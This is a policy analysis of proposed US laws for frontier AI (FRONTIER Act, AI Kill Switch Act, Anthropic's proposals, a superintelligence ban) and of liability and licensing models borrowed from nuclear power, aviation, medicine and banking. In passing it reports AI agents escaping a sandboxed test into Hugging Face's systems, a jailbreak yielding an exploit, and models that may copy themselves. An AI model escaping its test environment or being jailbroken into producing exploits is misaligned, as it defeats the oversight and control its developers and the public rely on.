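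No federal official, including the president, could use any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June, officials would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was and what would get the order lifted, and to notify Congress within three days. But they could also have kept the models offline for up to 45 days before any ordinary court review, compared with the 18 days the actual order lasted. Or, because one jailbreak that produces one exploit falls far short of the 50-death threshold for catastrophic risk, they could have avoided the section altogether by describing the export order as an ordinary national security measure.

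### Would the AI Kill Switch Act cover the July break-in?

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The draft that Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require certain companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order a company to use it or to take a milder step. Covered incidents include loss of control, interference with a shutdown, and an unintended act that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

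All of these count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a structured test. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and that the sponsors cited the attack only when they announced the bill on 23 July. The exclusion therefore wasn't written with this case in mind.

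The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and nobody controlled what the agents did inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't require to be in a controlled environment. A page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) describes models that escaped "a sandboxed testing environment". This description supports both arguments, and a court could accept either. Congress could settle the question by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects anyone who hasn't agreed to take part.

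The definition of a covered company is a second obstacle. The company must operate the technology, offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, no new model would qualify in its first year, and a model for internal use would never qualify. If it means large AI systems in general, OpenAI qualifies easily.

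The computing threshold is also odd, because a model could fall below it without changing. It covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices. At $2 an hour per chip, the example model's 2 × 10²⁶ operations cost about $108 million. If prices fell by 10%, the same computing would cost $97 million and the law would apparently stop applying. The secretary would revise the definitions every year, which could correct this.

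Unlike the EU's AI Act, the bill covers large hosts. In the hospital example, it would require the cloud company to have a way to stop a faulty model in 300 hospitals, provided the company earned enough from the technology.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have applied to the July break-in. Its reportable incidents include loss of control, a term it doesn't define, and it has no exclusion for tests. But reporting the break-in within 72 hours wouldn't have prevented it. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's cosponsors, wants to add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

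### Anthropic's two proposals

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold means the duties could cover a company with no sales, which the FRONTIER Act does not. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. The reports would cover internal models if they are substantially riskier than the public ones.

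The framework offers legislators several options for blocking a model. Under the strongest, an agency could forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Violations include missing reports, a biased or unqualified evaluator, and a finding that a model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. To limit abuse, legislators could bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, or require it to go to court.

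In October, Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge to do so, and only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. No other part of the government could suspend a model. Anthropic says the draft represents its June proposals, but it is narrower than the strongest version of those proposals. A model that could help someone design a virus over six months may pose a significant risk without posing an imminent one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

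Anthropic has an obvious interest in preventing another order like June's, but asking for a judge is fair given how officials made that order, as long as the judge can act within hours.

### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House, announced a plan on 3 September to ban companies permanently from developing or deploying superintelligence. They hadn't introduced a bill by mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

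Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. Because the definition includes AI that only matches humans, the ban would cover AGI. If AGI has already arrived, as Greg Brockman says, the ban would cover a product OpenAI already sells. A company that disagreed with him would keep building until a court decided what human performance means. The second half of the definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government.

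### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Whom it binds | Meaning of "deploy" | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | "Advanced" AI system | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies one | Giving access outside the developer's custody, including open release | Not deployment, but the developer must still join the testing |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Whoever trained the model or began to | Making it available to a third party, except mainly to develop or test it | Risk reports and verification for bigger developers; emergency orders for all |
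| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing | Companies that operate it, offer it to others and earn $500 million from it | No definition; depends on offering access | Probably outside the bill |
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models that Commerce's rules cover | Developers | First release, or deployment after substantial modification | Review is tied to release |
| Anthropic, June | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus revenue or spending | Developers | No definition; general access triggers a published report | Risk reports cover riskier internal models |
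| Anthropic, October | Frontier models | Developers | Unclear | A judge could halt use as well as release |
| Superintelligence ban | Human-level cognition, or power to dominate humans | Companies | Unclear | Banned, because development is |

| Proposal | Who may block | On what finding | If the government is silent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The ban applies automatically | Developer hasn't joined testing or supplied material | Release can probably go ahead | At least $1 million a day |
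| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead | Up to $1 million a day for most duties; $10 million a day and possible prison for defying an order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has happened | Release goes ahead; silence on an appeal means refusal | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, in effect | Developer hasn't carried out recommendations | Release can go ahead after the deadline | Unclear |
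| Anthropic, June | An agency or a court | A listed violation, including a significant risk | Release goes ahead | Fines that rise with global revenue |
| Anthropic, October | A federal judge | Foreseeable, imminent risk | Release goes ahead | Unclear |
| Superintelligence ban | The ban applies automatically | System meets the definition | Ban still applies | Unclear |

### A large developer's new model

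Suppose the developer of the 2 × 10²⁶ model earned $20 billion last year and has spent $30 billion on AI over three years. The developer's own tests show that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, though nobody appears to be planning an attack.

Under S. 2938, the developer submits to testing and can then release the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes its assessment and can release the model the same day. Its verifier may object but has to report only every six months, so the objection could come after the release. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an off switch. Anthropic's October draft probably couldn't be used to stop the release, because the danger isn't imminent.

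The American AI Security Act could address the problem if the NSA finds it within 60 days and recommends a fix. The strongest version of Anthropic's June framework could also address it. Whether the superintelligence ban applied would depend on how well the model did at all other tasks, which has little to do with the danger.

### A start-up's altered copy

Suppose a start-up with $2 million in revenue downloads an open-weight model big enough to count under every bill. It spends $200 on fine-tuning that removes the safeguards, then sells access to the modified model.

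S. 2938 would apply to the start-up if the change is "substantial", and perhaps just because the start-up owns the system. It is the only bill here that is clearly meant to cover a model after it passes to someone else. But it would apply in the same way to a harmless start-up that had taught the model to write legal letters, and two days of fines at the minimum rate would use up that start-up's revenue for a year.

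The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about whether the start-up has any duties. The Act counts the computation from both the original training and the fine-tuning, so the altered copy is a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as a company that trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and the start-up used a tiny fraction of that. The natural reading is that the start-up has no duties. Even on the other reading, it would have to provide only a report on the model and reports of serious incidents.

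Emergency orders have a similar gap. An order against the original model also covers versions that others have modified, but it binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A start-up that downloaded the model months earlier and has never spoken to the developer could argue that the order covers its version but does not bind the company.

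The start-up is far too small to be covered by the AI Kill Switch Act or Anthropic's June framework. Whether the American AI Security Act would cover it depends on the Commerce Department's regulations. A threshold high enough to exempt small businesses will usually exempt this one too, so the original developer's decision to publish and the host matter more than any paperwork from the start-up.

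### Developers that choose their own regulator

The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers come from *regulatory markets*, an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out in 2019. In their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private companies to work out how to achieve it. AI developers must buy regulation from one of these companies but can choose which. Competition gives the private regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. The government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

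The bill follows this quite closely. A licence applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and Commerce decides whether they are good enough. Commerce must also revoke the licence if technology makes the methods obsolete.

One objection is that a developer can choose a verifier for its leniency as well as its quality. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. There are so few frontier developers that a verifier might have only two clients, and it could lose half its income over one harsh report.

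The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry and to disclose their funding. They must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for the finished report to be softened before the government sees it. Commerce can order an extra assessment, and must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected. The yearly auditors, who check only whether a developer follows its own framework, can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depends on the result. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to Commerce.

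These are useful rules, but the developer still picks the verifier. Anthropic's June framework has the better idea of rating evaluators and assigning the good ones at random, perhaps paying them from a common industry fund. A lenient evaluator then couldn't expect more work as a reward. Anthropic's October draft appears weaker here, since evaluators would only register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them directly.

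The FRONTIER Act would also make licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without some protection, few companies would become verifiers, because none could pay a $1 trillion claim. But a cap on damages would give verifiers more reason to be careful.

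### Who can override the states?

The dispute over federal law is partly about whether it should replace the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

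Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have overridden state AI model laws for three years (ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026)). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful overall (*Congress Should Do Something* (2026)). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the override (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

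The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no end date. States couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. It's unclear whether "new" exempts laws already in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

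Developers would mostly face stricter duties than they do in California. They would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and penalties could grow daily. But the override of state law would start immediately, while the frameworks and audits wouldn't be due for a year, leaving a gap. Verification would start up to a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier able to take on work, so it would never start if no company earned a licence. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raised the same problem with an OpenAI proposal that would have displaced state law before qualified assessors existed. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

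Industry groups want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, said at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state laws burden small businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on its assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The small-business argument is also weak for laws on frontier AI, which hardly affect small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own state bill failed this year after the White House called it "unfixable".

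Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a law at least as strong as its framework. Its October draft would override some state laws anyway, such as California's, according to CNA.

Trahan has since changed her position. An outline she released on 19 November would make the federal law a floor, so stricter state laws would survive. Someone would still have to decide which laws are stricter. A state might give developers 15 days to report incidents but require reports from many more companies. It is hard to say whether that protects people better than a 72-hour deadline that applies to only a few companies.

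According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's new version would also add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, which is enough to pass the bill in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Trahan would need at least four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so she would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

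## How could a licence make one party answerable?

After an AI disaster, a court may spend years working out who controlled the deployment. A licence can settle much of that question in advance. Someone has to apply for it, and the law can make the applicant answerable for the system, whatever a later investigation finds about who controlled it. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, medicine and British banking all use a version of this approach.

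### Nuclear power

A nuclear power station has a designer, a builder, hundreds of suppliers and a company that runs it. In most nuclear countries, the law directs every claim after an accident to the company that runs the station, which lawyers call *channelling*. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) sets out the rules for 16 countries, nearly all of them European. The operator is whoever a public authority has designated or recognised as such. Victims have to show that an accident at the site caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. They can't sue the suppliers. The operator can recover money only from a person who caused the damage on purpose or from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it.

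Making one party answerable spares victims from finding out which supplier made a faulty valve. It also means a hundred suppliers don't each need a policy against the same accident, so the available insurance can provide more cover.

In return, most countries cap what the operator owes and make it hold insurance or other funds up to the cap. Under the Paris Convention, a country can't set the cap for an ordinary power station below €700 million. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), France uses that figure, the Netherlands requires €1.2 billion, and Germany has no cap but makes power plants hold €2.5 billion of cover. The Vienna Convention of 1963 allows a cap as low as $5 million at that year's gold price.

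In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, even if their own reactors weren't involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, including a possible 5% surcharge, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

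The biggest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, victims knew who owed them compensation, but the state had to provide most of the money. Japanese law puts unlimited liability on the operator, TEPCO, but requires only ¥120 billion of cover for a large reactor. By July 2026 TEPCO had received ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contract and ¥11,546.6 billion in grants from a state-backed compensation body, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The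 indemnity was less than 2% of the total.

Protecting suppliers also gives them less reason to be careful. India tried to avoid this with a 2010 law that let operators recover compensation from suppliers of defective equipment. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls this liability a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the country. India's new SHANTI Act removes operators' right to recover from suppliers unless a contract provides for it, and caps operators' own liability at between about $12 million and $360 million. *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that these caps may be too low for a catastrophe.

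### Aviation

Responsibility for an airliner is split between companies. In the United States, the FAA issues separate certificates for a design, for the company that builds it and for each finished aircraft, and an airline needs its own certificate to operate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the holder of a production certificate must make sure that every aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, and can't transfer the certificate. Once the aircraft is in service, the airline is primarily responsible for keeping it airworthy. Under the rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, hiring another company to do the maintenance doesn't relieve the airline of that responsibility. A similar rule for AI would stop a hospital or a developer from escaping a duty by outsourcing the work.

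Separate certificates help investigators see who failed to do their job. The Boeing 737 MAX 9 that lost a panel in January 2024 had been with its airline for only three months. Investigators found that four bolts were missing before the flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair without the required paperwork, so nobody inspected it after they closed it. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, blamed Boeing's training and supervision in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems with how it removed parts.

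A company named as responsible may still be careless, especially if the regulator lets it check its own work. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the agency and Boeing issued some of these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the job to Boeing in July 2026. An AI regulator could run a similar trial to decide how far to trust a developer's own testers.

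Two companies' duties can also leave some dangers uncovered. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds if the 737 MAX's flight-control software activated by mistake, but left that software out of their manuals. In the hospital example, a developer might similarly assume that a pharmacist checks every dose, while the hospital assumes that the model rarely gets one wrong.

### Medicines and banks

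Different companies may invent, make and pack a medicine, but EU law makes the holder of the marketing authorisation responsible for marketing it, even if the holder appoints a local representative. The holder also has to watch for side effects and update the warnings for as long as the medicine is on sale. A similar continuing duty would suit AI because its dangers may become visible only after release.

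A licensing system can fail if the licence holder is dishonest. The French company Servier sold Mediator from 1976 until 2009, although the drug could damage heart valves. Mediator was a diabetes drug, but doctors often prescribed it for weight loss. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter. The court also fined the French medicines agency for acting too slowly.

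American law on generic drugs has a different gap, which can leave patients with no company to hold liable for an inadequate warning. The maker of a generic must copy the brand-name drug's label, so the Supreme Court ruled in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients couldn't sue the generic's maker under state law over the warning. Most courts won't hold the brand-name company liable either, because it didn't sell the drug the patient took. A company running an exact copy of an approved AI model could be in the same position as the generic's maker, unable to change the safety instructions.

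British banking law makes individual managers answerable as well as banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to punish the heads of failed banks, because committees had made the large decisions and no individual had clearly been responsible. Since 2016, regulators have had to approve each senior manager before he or she starts the job, and banks have had to give them a statement of what each one is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine the manager, but they have to prove that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

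Regulators can hold a manager personally responsible as well as the company, as they did after TSB's failed computer upgrade in 2018. The bank moved its customers' accounts to a system built by a sister company, and many people couldn't reach their money. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. They also fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. Such cases are rare, and a personal fine of that size can't compensate victims. Still, a manager who personally answers for an AI release has a good reason to refuse it, so naming one would usefully add to the company's own liability.

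### One party or several?

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. If it isn't clear who that is, he suggested choosing the "best briber", the party best placed to pay others to take precautions.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making AI developers exclusively liable for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, whether or not they were careless, up to a cap that compulsory insurance would cover. Research cited in the paper finds that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers know more than operators do. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own funds, but thinks raising it far above $200 billion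 would mostly make companies do less rather than take more care.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that people could dispute what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes. This is a serious problem because an AI attack can be much harder to trace than a radiation leak.

The main alternative is *joint and several liability*. Victims can collect the whole sum from any responsible company, which can then try to recover the others' shares. Under *several* liability, each company owes only its own share, so if one company is bankrupt, victims may not recover its share.

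### A $10 billion accident

Suppose a fault in an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. Each of the three companies can take one precaution, and in this invented example all three are worth taking.

| Company | Most it can pay | Share of blame | Precaution | Cost | Cut in risk | Average harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $5 billion | 50% | Fix the model | $20 million | 0.5 points | $50 million |
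| Host | Over $10 billion | 20% | Monitor use and stop faults fast | $6 million | 0.2 points | $20 million |
| Operator | $1 billion | 30% | Have a person check the output | $6 million | 0.1 points | $10 million |

The next table assumes that each company cares only about money and pays only for its own precautions, and that insurers charge premiums that exactly match the risk.

| Who is liable | What victims recover | Precautions taken |
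|---|---|---|
| Each company for its own share | $8 billion | Developer's |
| All three, jointly and severally | $10 billion | Developer's and host's |
| Operator alone | $1 billion | None |
| Host alone | $10 billion | Host's |
| Developer alone, without insurance | $5 billion | Developer's |
| Developer alone, insured for $10 billion | $10 billion | Developer's |
| Developer alone, capped and insured at $3 billion | $3 billion | None |

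If each company owes only its own share, monitoring costs the host $6 million but saves it only 0.2% of $2 billion, or $4 million. Under joint and several liability, the host must also cover the $2 billion that the operator owes but can't pay. This doubles the host's saving to $8 million, so it pays for the monitoring. The $3 billion cap discourages the developer from fixing the model, because the fix costs $20 million and, with the cap, saves only $15 million in premiums.

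Contracts can improve on this. A developer insured for the full $10 billion saves $20 million in premiums if the host monitors and $10 million if the operator checks the output. It would gain by paying for both, or by making them a condition of access to the model. The companies would then take all three precautions, provided the developer can verify them. The developer here is what Calabresi called the best briber. Companies that share the loss could make similar deals, but each might wait for another to pay.

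Insurance premiums have to reflect each developer's risk to give developers a reason to make their models safer. If the insurer charges every developer the same, victims still recover $10 billion, but a developer saves nothing on its premium by fixing its model.

Contracts can also move the loss to a company that can't bear it. The developer might make the operator promise to repay all $10 billion, even though the operator has only $1 billion. A licensing law should therefore keep the licensee answerable to victims whatever its contracts say, and let the companies divide the loss between themselves afterwards.

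### Dividing the duties for AI

A sensible scheme would make one party pay first, as nuclear law does, and give each company separate duties, as aviation law does. The developer would be the first to compensate victims of a catastrophe, through compulsory insurance. The host and the operator would have their own duties, and either would become jointly liable if it broke one. Ordinary accidents, such as a single wrong dose of medicine, would stay under existing law.

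| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Developer; large hosts | Developer, before publishing; large hosts that run copies | Developer |
| Who pays victims first | Developer | Developer, for dangers it could have foreseen; the host too, for copies it runs | Developer |
| Who must be able to stop it | Host and developer | Host, for its own copies; nobody can stop private ones | Developer |
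| Which manager is named | Whoever approves release, and whoever can shut it down | Whoever approves publication | Whoever approves the model's permissions |
| When duties move or grow | Operator goes beyond the approved uses or tools | Someone removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability | Developer gives an outsider access |

A developer should answer for a model that another company hosts only if the developer can act when something goes wrong. A regulator could refuse the licence unless the developer's contract with the host lets the developer see serious faults and have the model stopped. This requirement would also settle what happens when a developer withdraws a model that the host still has the right to run.

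Nuclear law has a good procedure for handing over responsibility. When one operator sends radioactive material to another, liability under the Paris Convention passes at the point named in a written contract or, without a contract, when the receiver takes charge of the material. The receiver must have a direct economic interest in the material. The carrier normally gets a certificate showing that the liable operator has insurance.

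An AI law could copy this for substantial modifications. A company that changes a model would take over responsibility for the effects of the change, but the developer would remain jointly liable until that company had its own licence and insurance. This would stop a developer from passing a dangerous model to a company with no money. The developer would also stay responsible for faults that existed before the change.

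Whether a change counts as substantial should depend on what it does, since the EU's computation-based test misses dangerous changes that need little computation. Removing safeguards should count, and so should giving a model powerful tools outside the approved terms, or training that makes it much better at a dangerous task. If the hospital lets its dosing software order drugs as well as suggest doses, the hospital should answer for the orders.

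The nuclear procedure for transferring liability doesn't suit open weights well. When uranium moves from one site to another, the first site no longer has it, and the Paris Convention releases the first operator. A developer that publishes weights keeps its own copy while thousands of other people get copies too. A start-up that spends $200 removing the safeguards should be liable for its version, but it could never pay for a catastrophe. The original developer should therefore stay liable for harm from alterations it could have foreseen.

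That could stop developers from publishing their strongest models, because few insurers would cover the actions of unknown users. Supporters of open models can fairly object that insurers charge for uncertainty as well as danger, so a high premium doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. One compromise would be to end a developer's liability for later misuse once equally capable models are freely available elsewhere, since its own model would then add little risk.

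### What no licence reaches

A licence does nothing about a gang that runs stolen weights, a foreign developer that the state can't reach, or a dangerous model below the threshold. Secret military systems would probably be exempt. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centres, in which case a copy could run with no operator.

Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI agent to an identified legal person and having organisations admit only registered agents. In the hospital's chain of agents, this would at least show who is answerable for the agent that booked the courier. But criminals won't register, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the system has limits when some participants stay outside it.

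Victims in these cases need a fund. In Britain, motor insurers pay into one that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Frontier developers could set up a similar fund by copying Price-Anderson's second layer. There are far fewer developers than reactors, though, so six developers would each have to pay $2.5 billion to raise the same $15 billion.

Sharing losses would also give developers a reason to watch each other. American nuclear companies have an industry body that inspects their plants. According to Trout, when a utility's chief executive ignored warnings, this body shared them with the company's board and the regulator, which led to his removal. AI developers would find such inspections harder to accept, because an inspector from a rival might learn things that help the rival catch up.

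### Should approval protect the licensee?

A developer that has passed every test will say it did what the government asked. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for pesticides. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, it ruled 7 to 2 that people couldn't sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the federal regulator had approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The law firm Dechert says the reasoning also applies to other products covered by similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics.

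Makers of prescription drugs get less protection from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a label that the FDA had approved. The law on prescription drugs doesn't expressly forbid states to add labelling requirements, as the pesticide statute does. Under EU drug law, authorisation doesn't affect the civil or criminal liability of the manufacturer or the authorisation holder. Legislators writing an AI licence can therefore choose how much protection it gives.

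Protection makes the rules more predictable. A regulator with expert staff can weigh a model's benefits against its risks once, whereas juries in fifty states might each reach a different answer after seeing only the person the model hurt. Developers would also be more willing to apply for a licence that protected them.

But a regulator knows only what it learns from the tests and the developer. An outside regulator might well have missed Mythos 5's worst behaviour, as Anthropic's own checks did. Full protection from liability would also remove the developer's reason to do more than the licence requires. In the $10 billion example, a developer that found the fault after approval would save nothing by spending $20 million to fix it, and victims would recover nothing from the developer.

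Under a better rule, approval would protect a developer from punitive damages over risks it had disclosed, but the developer would still have to compensate victims. It should lose that protection if it hid test results or ignored new evidence. Its compulsory insurance would already limit the cost of an honest mistake.

### Should the state share the loss?

A state that approves a model could also pay part of the damages if the model causes a catastrophe. One reason is that the public gets many of the model's benefits. Another is that an agency might check models more carefully if its government had to pay. Promising the money in advance would also help victims. Under Price-Anderson, once the industry's money runs out, Congress has to consider further relief but doesn't have to provide it.

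But developers would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the worst losses. Trout says the prospect of a government bailout weakens a company's reasons to take care. Officials might also become too cautious, because refusing a useful model would cost the state nothing directly.

Courts have been reluctant to make governments pay for weak supervision. In September 2026 a court in Osaka held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence and ordered it to pay 103 Fukushima plaintiffs a total of about ¥90 million, but didn't hold the state liable. According to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026), the court thought the accident might well have happened even if the government had used its regulatory powers. By that reasoning, a state could avoid paying for a careless AI approval if a stricter review might also have missed the fault.

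The most workable arrangement is for the state to cover losses beyond what developers' own insurance covers, up to a fixed limit, and charge developers a yearly fee for it. The fee should depend on each developer's safety record, so that careless developers pay more than careful ones.

The case for making the state pay is much stronger when it orders a deployment or hires a company to carry one out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Department of Energy already covers the liability of the contractors that run its nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The department can still penalise them for safety violations.

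Elsewhere, victims may find that nobody has to pay. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a marine who drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about but the government didn't. In military cases, the government itself is often immune from being sued too. The supplier's duty to warn is still worth copying for AI.

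Suppose the Pentagon had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and Claude had then killed civilians through an error Anthropic had warned about. The Act protects companies from damages claims when they comply with its orders, but it gives victims no one else to claim from. A state that overrides a developer's safety objection should have to pay for the harm the developer warned about.
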